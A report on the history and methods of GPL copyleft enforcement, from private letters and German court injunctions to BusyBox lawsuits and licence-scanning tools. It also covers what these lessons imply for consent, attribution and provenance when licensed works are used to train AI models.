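# Copyleft enforcement and its lessons for consent, attribution and provenance in AI training data

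## How copyleft works and what AI training does with a licensed work

Copyleft is a way of licensing a work, common in software, that lets anyone copy and change it as long as they keep the same terms on any version they pass on. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which the Free Software Foundation (FSF), a US non-profit, published in 1989 and revised in 1991 and 2007. Companies have often put GPL software into their products and ignored the conditions, and authors have made many of them comply. AI developers now copy GPL software, along with books, pictures and web pages, to train their models. Can the methods that made companies comply with the GPL also give authors a say over AI training?

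In March 2026 the FSF announced that the training data of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, apparently included *Free as in Freedom*, a book whose copyright the foundation holds. The book is under a copyleft licence for documents that allows any use without payment, so instead of asking for money, the foundation urged developers to share the training inputs, the model, the configuration settings and the source code with every user. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* quotes this request, which is milder than the headline.

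### How the GPL uses copyright

Copyright law forbids copying, changing or distributing a program without permission, with some exceptions. An author could lift these restrictions by giving up the copyright, but according to the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?*, a middleman could then turn the program into a proprietary product and deny later users the freedom the author gave them. The project's programmers therefore keep their copyright and attach distribution terms to it.

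Enforcement relies on a short clause, section 5 in SPDX's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only*, a catalogue copy of the 1991 text. Under this clause, nobody has to accept the licence, since nobody signed it, but nothing else gives permission to modify or distribute the program. A company that has shipped the program is therefore either bound by the licence's conditions or has distributed someone else's work without permission. This reasoning applies only to acts that need permission, and the 2007 version of the licence expressly acknowledges fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

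In return, a distributor must keep the copyright notice and references to the licence on each copy, and include the licence text. Anyone who changes a file must mark the change and its date. The whole of any work that contains or derives from GPL code must be distributed under the GPL. A company that ships the program in compiled form, the machine code a device runs, must also provide the corresponding source, meaning the human-readable code and the scripts that control building and installation. Under version 2, the company can include the source with the product or enclose a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it to any third party for no more than the cost of doing so.

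A person who only runs the program owes none of this. The duties begin with distribution, a word that the drafters of version 2 borrowed from US copyright law and left undefined. They later learned that other countries' copyright laws give it other meanings, as the GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3* recounts, and replaced it with "convey". In the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007), to convey a work is to do something that would otherwise need copyright permission and that enables other people to make or receive copies. Letting a user interact with a program over a network, with no copy changing hands, is not conveying. Copies that a licensee makes and does not convey carry no conditions at all. (Authors who want to close the network gap can choose a sister licence, the GNU Affero GPL, which extends the source duty to modified programs that the public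 uses on a server.)

The duties also depend on how one work relates to another. Version 2 of the GPL covers any "work based on the Program", which it equates with a derivative work under copyright law, meaning a work that contains all or part of the program, whether verbatim, modified or translated. Putting an unrelated program on the same disk does not bring that program under the GPL. The license covers the output of a GPL program only if the content of that output is a work based on the program.

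A distributor who breaks the conditions loses the permission. Under version 2 of the GPL, the loss is automatic and permanent. Bradley Kuhn, who has spent most of his career enforcing the GPL, said in a talk that Edge reported in *Collaborative GPL enforcement* (2014) that even if a company starts complying, every further copy it distributes infringes until the copyright holder restores the company's rights. Customers who already have copies keep their own licences as long as they comply.

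This rule is strong but clumsy. A typical GNU/Linux distribution draws on the work of thousands of people, and a company that violates the licence by accident might have to ask every copyright holder for forgiveness. Version 3 therefore gives violators two ways to regain the licence. A violator who stops regains it provisionally, and then permanently if the copyright holder sends no notice within 60 days of the stop. A first-time violator who does receive a notice can still regain the licence permanently by curing the violation within 30 days of receiving it. *The Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement*, the code of conduct of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity that acts for developers, recommends the same leniency for version 2 programs when the violation was an honest mistake.

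### Permissive licences and ShareAlike

Many programmers use permissive licences such as MIT or BSD, which ask for much less than copyleft. These licences let a company include the code in a closed product, provided the author's notice stays with it. O'Reilly's *The GPL, LGPL, and Mozilla Licenses* explains that someone who builds on BSD code does not have to share the source of the result, while someone who builds on GPL code must impose the same limits on the next licensee. A tool that hands out MIT code without its notice still leaves out the main thing the author asked for.

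For texts and pictures, the closest counterpart to the GPL is the ShareAlike condition in some licences from Creative Commons, a non-profit. All Creative Commons licences require attribution. Those with ShareAlike also require anyone who shares an adaptation to use the same licence, but they have no equivalent of the GPL's requirement to provide corresponding source. The attribution and ShareAlike conditions apply only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it. The NonCommercial restriction in some of the licences applies more broadly, to every use that needs copyright permission, including private copying.

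### What happens to a work in training

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes generative AI as a supply chain that leads from creative works to data, datasets, a trained model, often further training called fine-tuning, a deployed service and finally its output. Different companies may control different links. An author enforcing a licence needs to know at which links the work is copied and at which its licence notice is lost.

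An AI developer makes a copy of a work as soon as they download it, and if the licence notice is inside the file, it is copied too. The FSF advises programmers to put a notice at the start of every source file for this sort of reason, but many projects keep the licence in a single file at the top of the repository. Web pages are harder to attribute. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) gives the example of a page with one author's text, another's comments and a third party's images, where the developer may know nothing about any of them except the page's address.

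The developer next filters the data, discarding duplicates and low-quality material, and cuts the rest into usable pieces. These steps can easily remove a licence notice, even if no one intends to hide where the code came from. Splitting a repository into individual files separates the code from a licence in the top-level directory. A boilerplate filter can delete header comments because they are nearly identical across thousands of files. Deduplication may discard the author's copy and keep someone else's that has already lost its header.

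During training, software converts the text into numbers and adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numerical values that determine its behaviour, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Training treats a notice that survived the filter like any other text. The weights contain no field that links a pattern to an author or a licence.

A model's weights mostly capture general regularities, but a model can also memorise a particular passage, storing it closely enough that someone can extract it. Creative Commons notes in its 2026 brief that developers do not design models to store training data, and in its guide to training that models sometimes do so anyway. According to the guide, the only current way to detect memorisation is to find an output substantially similar to the original. If testers find no such output, the model may still have memorised passages.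 Finding one does not settle whether the copy infringes.

What the GPL then requires depends a good deal on what the developer does with the results:

- **Keeping the dataset in-house.** On a plain reading of version 3, private copies carry no conditions, so the licence itself may permit this copying even where the law would demand permission.
- **Publishing the dataset.** The GPL files in it go to other people and must keep their notices. The rest of the collection does not become GPL material merely by sitting beside them.
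- **Publishing the weights.** Copies of the model change hands, but whether a model is a derivative work of the code in its training set is open. A notice from a version 2 project, which rfontana (2026) quotes in *Is it free software?*, states frankly that the point is unsettled, and that if the model is a derivative work and no exception applies, anyone distributing it must use the GPL.
- **Selling access to a service.** The weights stay on the developer's servers, which looks like the network use that version 3 leaves free. If the service sends a user a recognisable stretch of GPL code, however, a copy of that code has changed hands whatever the status of the weights.

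All this assumes that the developer needed a licence. Creative Commons (2025) says copyright law often permits training, so its licence conditions have limited application and choosing a stricter licence is not an effective way to block it. Whether the law permits training depends on fair use in the United States and on an exception for text and data mining in the European Union. Herbold, Valerius and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications*, go further and conclude that there are no problems so long as the model memorises no personal or licensed data. That conclusion is too broad for commercial developers, whom they advise to check local rules, because copying starts when the data is collected, before the model exists. They also warn that a strong copyleft licence, strictly enforced, could arguably extend to the model, the training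 code and any new data together.

### Consent, attribution, provenance and opt-out

People arguing about training data tend to confuse four concepts. Consent is an author's permission for a use. Attribution means naming the author and keeping the licence notice when passing on the work or part of it. Provenance is the record of where a work came from, who made it, what terms apply to it, and what people have since done with it. An opt-out is a refusal that the author has to express, or the use goes ahead.

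A developer could publish a perfect list of every page it crawled, which would be good provenance, without asking any author's permission. Someone who dedicates a photograph to the public domain has consented to nearly everything and has no licence term that lets them demand credit. Attribution can also be minimal. Creative Commons suggests that for training it could be a simple link to the source of the dataset, and such a link may not name any author.

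Consent also has a scope. Writing about personal data, Herbold and colleagues find it unclear whether a person who let a website store her details has also agreed to the training of a model, to an application built on it, or to the reproduction of her data for strangers. A programmer who chose the GPL in the 1990s is in a similar position, because she agreed to copying for any purpose, but on conditions that the drafters wrote with programs in mind.

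In GPL software, one header comment does most of these jobs. It names the author and year, grants permission and points to the license terms, and later programmers extend the history by adding notices of their changes. The author needs no opt-out because permission is withheld by default. But a filter that deletes the header removes the visible evidence of all this.

### Five requirements and one parser

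To enforce any of these terms, somebody has to find the use, prove it, and show that it breaches a right. Somebody must also be able to act on the breach, and the remedy must matter. No statute or licence lists these five requirements, but this report uses them to compare the record of copyleft enforcement with AI training. A case can fail if any one of them is missing.

Suppose a programmer writes a parser, a small program that reads configuration files, and releases it under version 2 of the GPL. A manufacturer compiles it into the software of a home router and sells the router with neither the source nor an offer of it. Discovering the use falls to customers. Kuhn told his audience that his organisation received violation reports from users weekly or more often, typically about devices such as televisions and routers. An investigator can prove the use by extracting and examining the copy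 in any of the routers. The manufacturer has clearly breached the licence by distributing compiled code without the source. The programmer holds the copyright and can act or appoint an agent. The manufacturer can remedy the breach by handing over source that builds, which customers can then use. The source released through one such dispute, over the Linksys WRT54G router, became the starting point of OpenWrt, a replacement system for routers. Software Freedom Conservancy argues that some financial penalty is also needed, or bad actors will wait until an enforcer calls before they read the licence.

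Suppose an AI developer downloads the same parser from a public repository, filters it, trains a model on it and sells access to a coding assistant. No customer receives a device containing the parser, so the programmer may learn of the use only if the developer publishes its dataset or the assistant reproduces her code. A user who receives twenty lines of that code without a notice has no reason to complain, because the parser works.

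Proof is harder too. A long verbatim match is good evidence of memorisation, but a short one may mean little, since there are few sensible ways to read a simple file format. If other projects had copied the parser, the model may have learned it from one of them. As above, whether a right has been infringed is a separate question at each stage, and the answer may differ for the private copy, the weights and the twenty lines. Only the person able to act stays the same, because the programmer owns the same copyright in both cases.

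The remedy changes most, because releasing the parser's source would achieve nothing when it was already public. The developer can easily remove the parser from the dataset, but that leaves the trained weights unchanged. In 2024, Herbold and colleagues considered selectively removing data from a trained model an unsolved problem, which left either expensive retraining or a filter that blocks the output while the weights stay in use. The programmer could ask for her name and notice to appear beside any lines the assistant reproduces, if the developer can recognise them as hers. Or she could ask for the training inputs and the model itself, as the FSF urged over its book, but that is a far larger demand than the source of one router.

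## 1989 to 2010: private letters, then court orders

For nearly twenty years after it published the GPL, the Free Software Foundation enforced the licence by private letter. Its general counsel, the Columbia law professor Eben Moglen (2001), wrote that he had done this dozens of times in almost ten years without going to court.

A case usually started with an email from someone who had noticed GPL code in a product. The foundation asked that person to help establish the facts, investigated further and then contacted the company. This first contact was usually enough, because the company had believed it was complying and was glad of advice. For large or long-running violations, the foundation worked with the company to set up a compliance programme under senior managers, who reported regularly to the foundation and the company's board.

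Moglen never insisted on damages and rarely asked for a public admission. In the early years, he wrote, an expensive lawsuit might have destroyed the foundation. The policy worked, so the foundation kept it after that danger had passed. But the foundation could enforce the license only for programs whose copyright it held, because it had written them or their authors had assigned their rights to it.

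### Why companies settled

A company that received one of these letters had little to gain by fighting. If the company argued that the GPL was invalid or that it had never accepted the license, it gave up its only permission to distribute the program. Compliance usually meant publishing source code that the company or its supplier already had, while losing a lawsuit could stop it from shipping the product.

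Moglen also relied on reputation. By 2001 an industry had grown up around free software, and he thought customers, business partners and good programmers would avoid a company known for stealing it. Once or twice, when businesses had disguised GPL code and were selling it as their own, he approached their customers and asked why they would pay for an infringing copy when the original was free. This is his account of his own work, and outsiders can check very little of it because the settlements were private.

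The best-known early case involved NeXT, the computer company that Steve Jobs founded after leaving Apple. *GCC, LLVM, Copyleft, Companies, and Non-Profits* (2014), a post on Kuhn's blog, calls it the earliest publicly discussed major GPL violation. But the foundation's founder, Richard Stallman, wrote in *GPL ramifications and purpose* (1993) that Jobs asked him before NeXT released anything.

NeXT had written an extension that let GCC, the GNU project's compiler, handle Objective-C. Jobs wanted to ship the extension as proprietary compiled files and have users link them with GCC at home. Because the GPL doesn't restrict private use, Stallman at first saw no legal basis for objecting, but he told Jobs he would have to ask a lawyer. The lawyer said there was a basis, because the files implied the presence of GCC and distributing them was therefore a way of distributing a larger program that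 included it. NeXT then released the extension as free software. Stallman doubted that Jobs would have listened if he had called the plan legal and asked him to drop it anyway.

No court tested the lawyer's theory, and NeXT's release was less useful than it sounds. InformIT's *The Failure of the GPL* points out that NeXT released only the compiler code and kept the more complex runtime library, which Objective-C programs need to run. The GNU project had to write its own library. NeXT had no interest in supporting it and kept developing a separate version of the compiler, which GCC's developers struggled to merge with theirs. There is little evidence that public pressure played a part. In a 2013 mailing list post, RF reported finding only a few Usenet posts from around that time and thought that talk of a "public outcry" was probably exaggerated.

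### How six projects guarded their code

Siobhán O'Mahony (2003), in *Guarding the Commons*, studied enforcement from the projects' side, asking how people who give their code away stop companies from taking it over. Between April 2000 and April 2001 she spent more than 90 hours at 27 meetings and conferences and interviewed 75 contributors to open source projects. She then studied six projects more closely: GNU, the Linux kernel, the Apache web server, the Debian distribution, the GNOME desktop and the Linux Standards Base. She coded over 54,000 lines of text from the interviews and other material and identified seven tactics.

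| Tactic | Projects using it (of 6) |
|---|---|
| A licence that restricts proprietary use | 5 |
| Legal or social sanctions against violators | 6 |
| Forming a legal entity | 5 |
| Moving copyrights to a foundation | 4 |
| Registering a name or logo as a trademark | 6 |
| Moving trademarks to a foundation | 5 |
| Actively defending the project's name | 6 |

Apache's permissive licence was the exception because it allows proprietary versions. Apache still defended its name and asked its core developers to assign their copyrights.

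Formal legal pressure was most evident at GNU, but O'Mahony found informal pressure in all six projects. Contributors named and criticised violators on public mailing lists, where customers and other programmers would see the criticism. Her informants considered this their main way to enforce the licence, and none knew of a court case that had required anyone to defend the GPL.

Reports of violations were frequent but unreliable. One informant received two to five a week but found a valid violation only about once every two weeks, so roughly three-quarters or more of the reports were invalid. When a violation was real, the enforcer asked the company to comply and to appoint a compliance officer senior enough to deal with the next problem.

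The least popular tactic was moving copyrights to a foundation. Lawyers favoured it because a single owner can act without first finding hundreds of others. The kernel's founder called it "amoral" and said contributors felt safer when no one person could change the licence. Leaving copyrights with the contributors prevented the kernel's leaders from changing the licence on their own, but it also left nobody to enforce the licence for the whole project.

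O'Mahony chose large, mature projects that had already attracted commercial interest, and most of her information came from their own contributors. Her study is good evidence of what successful projects did, but it cannot show how often these tactics worked or what happened to projects too small to have a foundation or an audience.

### Linksys and the limits of patience

The private method faced a harder case in June 2003, when Andrew Miklas wrote to the Linux kernel mailing list about a popular wireless router (*Linksys WRT54G and the GPL*, 2003). He did not own the router, but he had downloaded its firmware, the software built into the device, from Linksys's website. He cut off the first part of the file and opened the rest, a file system image that contained Linux and BusyBox, a GPL program that packs many small system commands into one. A Linksys employee had already confirmed to him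 that the router used Linux, then stopped answering his emails.

The Free Software Foundation brought the affected copyright holders together and negotiated with Linksys and its new owner, Cisco. David Turner, the foundation's compliance engineer, defended keeping the talks private in a public statement that September, *Linksys/Cisco GPL Violations* (2003). He wrote that engineers and product managers generally want to fix a mistake, while lawyers are afraid to admit one, so adding lawyers usually slows a case down. In his experience, separate lawsuits by individual authors also made compliance harder to obtain.

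People involved disagreed about whether publicity helped. In a second post, *Linksys WRT54G*, Miklas (2003) credited "a bit of public pressure" with getting Linksys to put source code online. Kuhn said in the talk Edge reported that going public had made the case take much longer. Developers soon found the published code incomplete, so both could be right if publicity brought a quick first release but delayed a complete one.

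Harald Welte (2004), a German programmer and one of the copyright holders, estimated in *Enforcing the GNU GPL* that a full release took about four months. He wrote that such products usually stayed on the market for only three to six months, so a company could stall for most of a product's life by publishing one incomplete version after another. Kuhn remembered 30 or 40 weekly conference calls at which Welte asked why the foundation had not sued, and Kuhn later conceded that Welte had been right. The final release worked, apart from two proprietary kernel modules, and Welte thought Linksys benefited from it, since many people bought the router because they could modify it.

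But new Linksys products kept appearing without source code. Each time, the foundation complained and Linksys released some code. In December 2008, after five years of this, the foundation filed its first compliance lawsuit, against Cisco. Jonathan Corbet (2008), in *The FSF raises the stakes for Cisco*, thought negligence more likely than malice. Manufacturers in East Asia supplied the hardware with the software already installed, and Cisco may not have known what it contained. The foundation argued in effect that Cisco should check its suppliers' work instead of leaving the authors to do it. The two sides later reached an agreement (Linux Pro Magazine, *FSF Sues Cisco for GPL Violations*).

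### The German courts

Welte began pursuing violators in late 2003 and launched gpl-violations.org in January 2004 to handle the growing number of cases. He thought a company had no economic reason to comply if breaking the licence cost it nothing, so he set out to make violations expensive through publicity, legal costs and claims for damages.

After a customer reported a product, Welte bought it, examined it and sent the seller a formal warning. The seller then had about two weeks to sign a declaration that it would stop infringing. If it signed, the two sides negotiated over damages and information, perhaps with a grace period for stock already made. If it refused, Welte hired a technical expert and applied for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before a full trial.

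Sitecom's wireless router contained netfilter/iptables, the Linux firewall software whose development Welte led. The firmware on Sitecom's website came with no source code and no mention of the GPL. Welte sent the company a warning on 18 March 2004 and, when it refused to comply, applied to the court on 1 April. The court issued an injunction the next day and upheld it after a hearing in May.

In its *Judgment*, the District Court of Munich I rejected the idea that publishing under the GPL gives up copyright. It treated the licence as standard business terms, which German law checks for unfairness, and decided that a commercial software company could be expected to read them in English. It also upheld the clause that automatically ends a violator's permission, reasoning that the loss was not especially severe because the violator could regain the right by accepting and following the conditions.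 Kuhn's reading is stricter, since under it the copyright holder has to restore the permission.

If the central terms were invalid, the judges thought there was a good case that no licence existed and that any use of the software was illegal, so Sitecom would lose either way. The order barred Sitecom from distributing netfilter/iptables without the licence text, a reference to the GPL and the source code, but it did not ban the router's software outright. The parties later settled, and by June 2005 Sitecom had posted the GPL's terms on its website, according to WilmerHale's *Second Injunction Enforcing GPL Issued in Germany*. The law firm also describes a second Munich injunction, in April 2005, against the firewall maker Fortinet, which agreed within weeks to supply its source code on request.

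The most detailed ruling on proof came from Frankfurt in 2006. Alexander Terekhov (2006) posted a translation to a mailing list under the title *German-GPL victorious in Frankfurt district court*. D-Link had sold a network storage device without the GPL text or the source code. It promised to stop but denied any legal obligation and would not pay Welte's costs. According to LinuxDevices, D-Link's lawyer wrote that the company did not consider the GPL legally binding, despite the Munich judgment.

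Welte had not written any of the three kernel components at issue. Their authors, Werner Almesberger and David Woodhouse, had transferred exclusive rights to him by contract so that he could enforce the licence. D-Link questioned their authorship. The court pointed to their names in the source code, which under German law create a presumption of authorship, and D-Link failed to rebut it. The documentation for one component, initrd, named a second author, and Welte had to explain that each of initrd's two named authors had written a separate piece and someone had later joined them.

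To prove the copying, Welte recorded what the device displayed as it started up. He also unpacked the firmware from D-Link's website and listed strings of text that very probably came from the three components. The court found this sufficient because D-Link offered no other explanation for the strings. D-Link was liable even though it was only a distributor and did not know what its parent company had put in the device. D-Link argued that the GPL broke competition law, but the court did not need to decide that, because an invalid licence would have left D-Link with no permission to use the components.

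The court awarded Welte €2,871.44 for his lawyer's letter, the test purchase and four hours of technical work, but no damages for the infringement itself. It also ordered D-Link to tell him how many devices it had sold, who its commercial buyers were and who had supplied it. A decade later, Miriam Ballhausen, a lawyer at the firm that had represented Welte in Frankfurt, reviewed the German cases in a talk reported in Paul Brown's *Enforcement and compliance for the GPL and similar licenses* (2016). She said that courts had still awarded no damages, although one in Cologne had ruled in 2014 that a defendant would owe its profits. She also said that companies tended to ignore friendly letters and that courts often found them unclear, which is nearly the opposite of Moglen's experience.

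In 2007 a Munich court ruled against Skype for selling another company's Linux-based telephone without meeting the terms of the GPL. EDRi's *A German court held Skype responsible for having failed to meet GPL terms* (2007) reports that the manufacturer had added a leaflet with web addresses for the source code, but the court found the information too vague. Skype appealed, then dropped its arguments at a hearing in May 2008, and the ruling became binding, according to LWN's *The GPL wins in Germany* (2008).

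Most of Welte's cases never reached a judge. *About the gpl-violations.org project*, the project's own account, counts 100 finished cases by June 2006 and describes every one as a legal success, in or out of court. It does not record how many of the companies released working source code.

### Jacobsen v. Katzer: condition or promise

American courts had a different question to settle. If someone breaks a free licence, have they infringed copyright or only broken a contract?

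The answer depends on whether the licence's terms are conditions of its permission or promises by the copier. If an author allows copying on condition that the copier names her, a copier who leaves out her name has no permission and infringes her copyright. If she allows copying in return for a promise to name her, a copier who leaves out her name still has permission but has broken the promise.

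The remedies an author can win depend on whether she sues for breach of contract or copyright infringement. Contract damages generally make up for lost money, and an author who charges nothing has trouble showing any loss. Copyright law lets a court order the infringer to stop. It also lets an author who registered her work in time claim damages within a range set by statute, without proving what she lost.

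Robert Jacobsen led a volunteer project that wrote DecoderPro, a program for configuring the chips in model trains. The project released it under the Artistic License, which requires people who distribute modified versions to keep the copyright notices and describe their changes, though it is not a copyleft licence. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program that included files from DecoderPro without the authors' names, the copyright notices, any reference to the licence or a description of the changes.

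Jacobsen sued in California and asked for a preliminary injunction, which the district court refused in August 2007. The court considered the licence so broad that leaving out the credits might breach a contract but did not infringe copyright.

The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which heard the appeal because the suit also involved patents, disagreed in August 2008. It noted that the licence called its terms conditions and granted permission "provided that" the user met them, a phrase that normally creates a condition under California contract law. The court also found that an author who charges nothing still has an interest worth protecting, because credit and a record of changes bring a project users, reputation and improvements. It added that such terms might mean very little without court orders to stop violators, since money damages are so hard to calculate.

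The GPL uses the same "provided that" wording for its own duties, so the decision also helped copyleft authors. The appeals court sent the case back, but in January 2009 the district court again refused Jacobsen a preliminary injunction. The Supreme Court had ruled two months earlier, in a case about naval sonar, that anyone seeking such an injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely. Jacobsen had offered no evidence of a specific harm to himself or his project. The Munich court had required much less of Welte. It held that he did not have to tolerate the violation until a full trial, and that Sitecom had shown no serious harm to itself. Jacobsen's case settled in 2010, with Katzer agreeing to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent injunction.

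### The BusyBox suits

While Jacobsen's appeal was pending, two BusyBox developers, Erik Andersen and Rob Landley, began the first series of American lawsuits over GPL compliance. The Software Freedom Law Center, a non-profit law firm that Moglen had founded, filed the first in September 2007 against Monsoon Multimedia, which settled within weeks. Most of the suits that followed also settled. In December 2009 the centre sued 14 electronics companies at once on behalf of Andersen and the Software Freedom Conservancy, which had become the developers' enforcement agent.

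One of the 14, the television maker Westinghouse Digital Electronics, was winding up its business and stopped defending the case. In July 2010 a federal court in New York entered a default judgment against it. The court set statutory damages at $30,000 and tripled them to $90,000 because the infringement was wilful. It also barred the company from distributing BusyBox and ordered it to hand over its remaining infringing televisions. The ruling is a weak precedent because nobody argued the other side, but it shows how much a court could award over a program distributed at no charge.

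A settlement generally required more than a payment. Kuhn said the Conservancy first asked the company for the complete source and tried to build it. The build almost always failed, and the Conservancy sent the company a report of what was missing. The median case took five to seven rounds, and the longest took 23. The Conservancy then asked the company to pay for the hours it had spent. Kuhn had opposed asking for money until a colleague asked him whether the donors, most of whom already complied, should pay for enforcement instead.

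The Conservancy also used its BusyBox claims to seek source code for the Linux kernel, whose authors were mostly not suing anyone. Nearly every device that contained BusyBox also contained the kernel, and the Conservancy asked for the source of both before it would restore a company's right to distribute BusyBox. Bruce Perens, a programmer who advised companies on such settlements, said the terms also let the Conservancy examine new products before release for three years, at about $5,000 per product.

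By January 2012 Landley regretted starting the suits and was writing Toybox, a replacement for BusyBox under a permissive licence. The kernel developer Matthew Garrett had criticised plans for such a replacement. A reader posting as dskoll (2012) said in *Garrett*, a comment thread on the Linux news site LWN, that there was nothing wrong with writing one. Most of the people involved in the dispute then joined the thread.

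Landley said that the suits had added no code to BusyBox and had driven more than one company away from Linux altogether. He thought they were a large part of why Google kept GPL code out of most of Android above the kernel. He also resented others using his code to enforce the licence on theirs. He said kernel developers who wanted to enforce the kernel's licence could sue over their own copyrights.

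Tim Bird, a Sony engineer who supported the replacement, had a narrower worry. He wrote that Sony checked its products, but that one careless subcontractor in an obscure product group could give the Conservancy a say over all of Sony's Linux devices. For Sony, the legal risk of using BusyBox far outweighed its value.

Garrett replied that replacing BusyBox helps a company only if BusyBox is the one component whose licence it is breaking. If the company is also withholding the kernel's source, the replacement only removes the person likely to sue. He asked how many companies had been sued over BusyBox while complying with every other GPL licence. Landley knew of at least three but did not name them. Other commenters pointed out that a company could avoid the problem by publishing its source, and that a company that left Linux to avoid sharing code had not been sharing any.

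The two sides were partly judging the suits by different results. Landley looked for improvements to BusyBox and found none, and nobody in the thread contradicted him. But the GPL requires companies to supply source code whether or not they have improved it, and some of the suits did get source code released. The source that Samsung released in its settlement became the basis of SamyGO, a project that adds features such as video recording to certain Samsung televisions. One commenter said that enforcement had also brought a lot of hardware support into other projects.

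Landley's point about companies leaving Linux is harder to test. Linksys did move the WRT54G series to a proprietary operating system, but a reader of Corbet's article attributed the move to cheaper parts. Landley's claim about Android rests mainly on his word, although Bird's comments show that at least one large manufacturer was willing to pay for a way to avoid the Conservancy.

### What was easy with physical devices

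Finding the use and proving it were the easiest of the five enforcement requirements to meet. In the D-Link case, the device and four hours of technical work together cost about €790, and tools that scan firmware automatically later made the search even faster.

Showing that the use breached a right was also fairly easy when a product contained a whole GPL program with its authors' names in the source. It was much harder when a company had written its own code to work with a GPL program. Kuhn and the Conservancy's lawyers believed that kernel modules almost always fall under the GPL, but many corporate lawyers disagreed, and there was little case law to settle the question.

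Finding someone able to act took more work. Welte needed signed contracts before he could enforce the rights of Almesberger and Woodhouse, and the American suits depended on a few BusyBox authors. When Landley withdrew his support, the Conservancy could continue only because other authors still wanted it to. (Some copyright holders later sued for their own profit, and the non-profit groups put their principles in writing.)

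The remedy was valuable but slow, and the product might no longer be on sale by the time working source code arrived. From 2007 onwards, the Conservancy always had more than 100 violations waiting, and by 2014 it had more than 300.

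## From the 2000s: software that finds and records licence terms

Welte could prove D-Link's violation by hand because he was looking for three components he already knew. A company that wants to comply has a harder job, because it has to find every component in its product, including those its suppliers never mentioned, and work out the licence of each. From the 2000s onwards, programmers wrote tools to help with both tasks, and industry groups agreed on formats for passing the results between companies.

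### Reading licences in source code

A licence scanner looks for licence texts and notices in a program's source files. Simple searching doesn't work well because authors put them in different places, such as header comments, a README or a separate LICENSE file, and often change the wording. A scanner therefore strips out comment symbols and line breaks and compares what is left with a library of known texts.

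*From One to Hundreds* (2020) describes how ScanCode, an open source scanner from the company nexB, lists a project's files, sorts them by type and then applies its detection rules. Its index holds more than 32,000 licence texts and variants, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). ScanCode reports copyright notices as well as licences. FOSSology, an older scanner that began at Hewlett-Packard, includes a detector called Monk that measures how similar a text is to a known licence. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (2025) explains that this lets Monk recognise inexact copies.

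Text matching can't identify the licence of code that someone has pasted in without its licence notice. Instead, a tool can compute a fingerprint, a short string derived from a file's contents, and look it up in a database of published software. *Efficient Prior Publication Identification for Open Source Code* (2022) describes a scanner that checks fingerprints against Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. A directory's fingerprint depends on the fingerprints of everything inside it, so one match can identify thousands of files. But changing a single character changes a file's fingerprint completely. Commercial scanners such as Black Duck's also compare fragments, so they can find a copied function inside a larger file.

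There is little independent evidence of how accurate licence scanners are. *The Software Heritage License Dataset (2022 Edition)* (2023) reports that the industry generally assumes ScanCode is the best, but the paper's authors knew of no third-party scientific benchmark. *From One to Hundreds* cites a 2019 comparison in which ScanCode performed about as well as FOSSology, identifying over 83% of licences.

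Even if a scanner reads every licence statement correctly, the terms may remain unclear. In Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026), Kuhn gives the example of a project in which one file contains the GPL and another says the GPL applies except that commercial modification and redistribution are prohibited. A scanner can find both files, but a person has to decide what a user may do.

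### One firmware image, from unpacking to a list

Firmware is harder to examine because the buyer usually gets only compiled code. *FOSS compliance engineering in the embedded industry* (Coughlan and Hemel, 2009) shows how to examine it, using a ready-made OpenWrt image for routers with one family of Broadcom chips.

Most of the image is compressed, so it looks like random bytes, but many compressed files and file systems begin with a recognisable marker. The engineer finds one for the gzip format 28 bytes into the image and unpacks a small program that only loads the kernel. The kernel itself starts at byte 2,316 and is compressed in another format, LZMA, which has no consistent marker and is easy to miss. Once unpacked, the kernel contains readable text from Linux.

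Further on, a long run of zeros ends at the marker for SquashFS, a compressed file system that holds the router's other programs. The usual unpacking tool fails because the file system also uses LZMA, so the engineer builds a suitable version from OpenWrt's source code. All this often takes only a few minutes.

OpenWrt publishes its source, so the demonstration ends there. Suppose, though, that a manufacturer sold a router with similar firmware and with U-Boot, a GPL program that starts the device, already on its chip. The engineer would search the unpacked files for telltale text such as "BusyBox v". She would then look for source code, or a written offer of it, on the box, in the manual, on any leaflet and in the router's menus. If the manual offered source for the Linux kernel only, her list might look like this:

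| Component | Evidence | Licence | Offer found | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Text in the unpacked kernel | GPL | Yes, in the manual | Request the source and try to build it |
| BusyBox | "BusyBox v" in the file system | GPL | No | Report a missing source offer |
| U-Boot | Start-up text read from the device | GPL | No | Report a missing source offer |
| Dropbear (remote login) | Program in the file system | Permissive | Not needed | Check for the author's notice |

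She would find U-Boot only by connecting to the router, because firmware updates usually don't include the start-up program. She also shouldn't report a violation just because the manufacturer's website has no source code. Coughlan and Hemel write that this was one of the most common mistaken reports gpl-violations.org received, since a written offer to supply it is enough. Software Freedom Conservancy now asks people who submit source code for review to record the wording of the offer and where they found it.

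The kernel, the one component with an offer, could take the most work, because the engineer has to check that the source matches the product. Brown mentions a defendant who linked to the source of an outdated version. *A build system aimed at license compliance* (Edge, 2026) covers a talk in which Denver Gingerich, the Conservancy's director of compliance, described a complete release. The release for the OpenWrt One, a router the Conservancy helped develop, is 1.2 gigabytes and includes the packages, the settings and the tools needed to compile them. The instructions for compiling and installing it are 24 lines long. Companies have sent the Conservancy releases of up to 20 gigabytes with a lot of irrelevant material.

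### Searching for thousands of programs at once

An engineer working by hand can check only for programs she thinks of. Hemel, Kalleberg and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Software License Violations Through Binary Code Clone Detection*, describe the Binary Analysis Tool, which unpacks firmware automatically and compares it with open source packages. Their database held about 42 million strings, such as error messages, from 1.7 million source files. Strings are useful evidence because they usually survive compilation and change little between versions.

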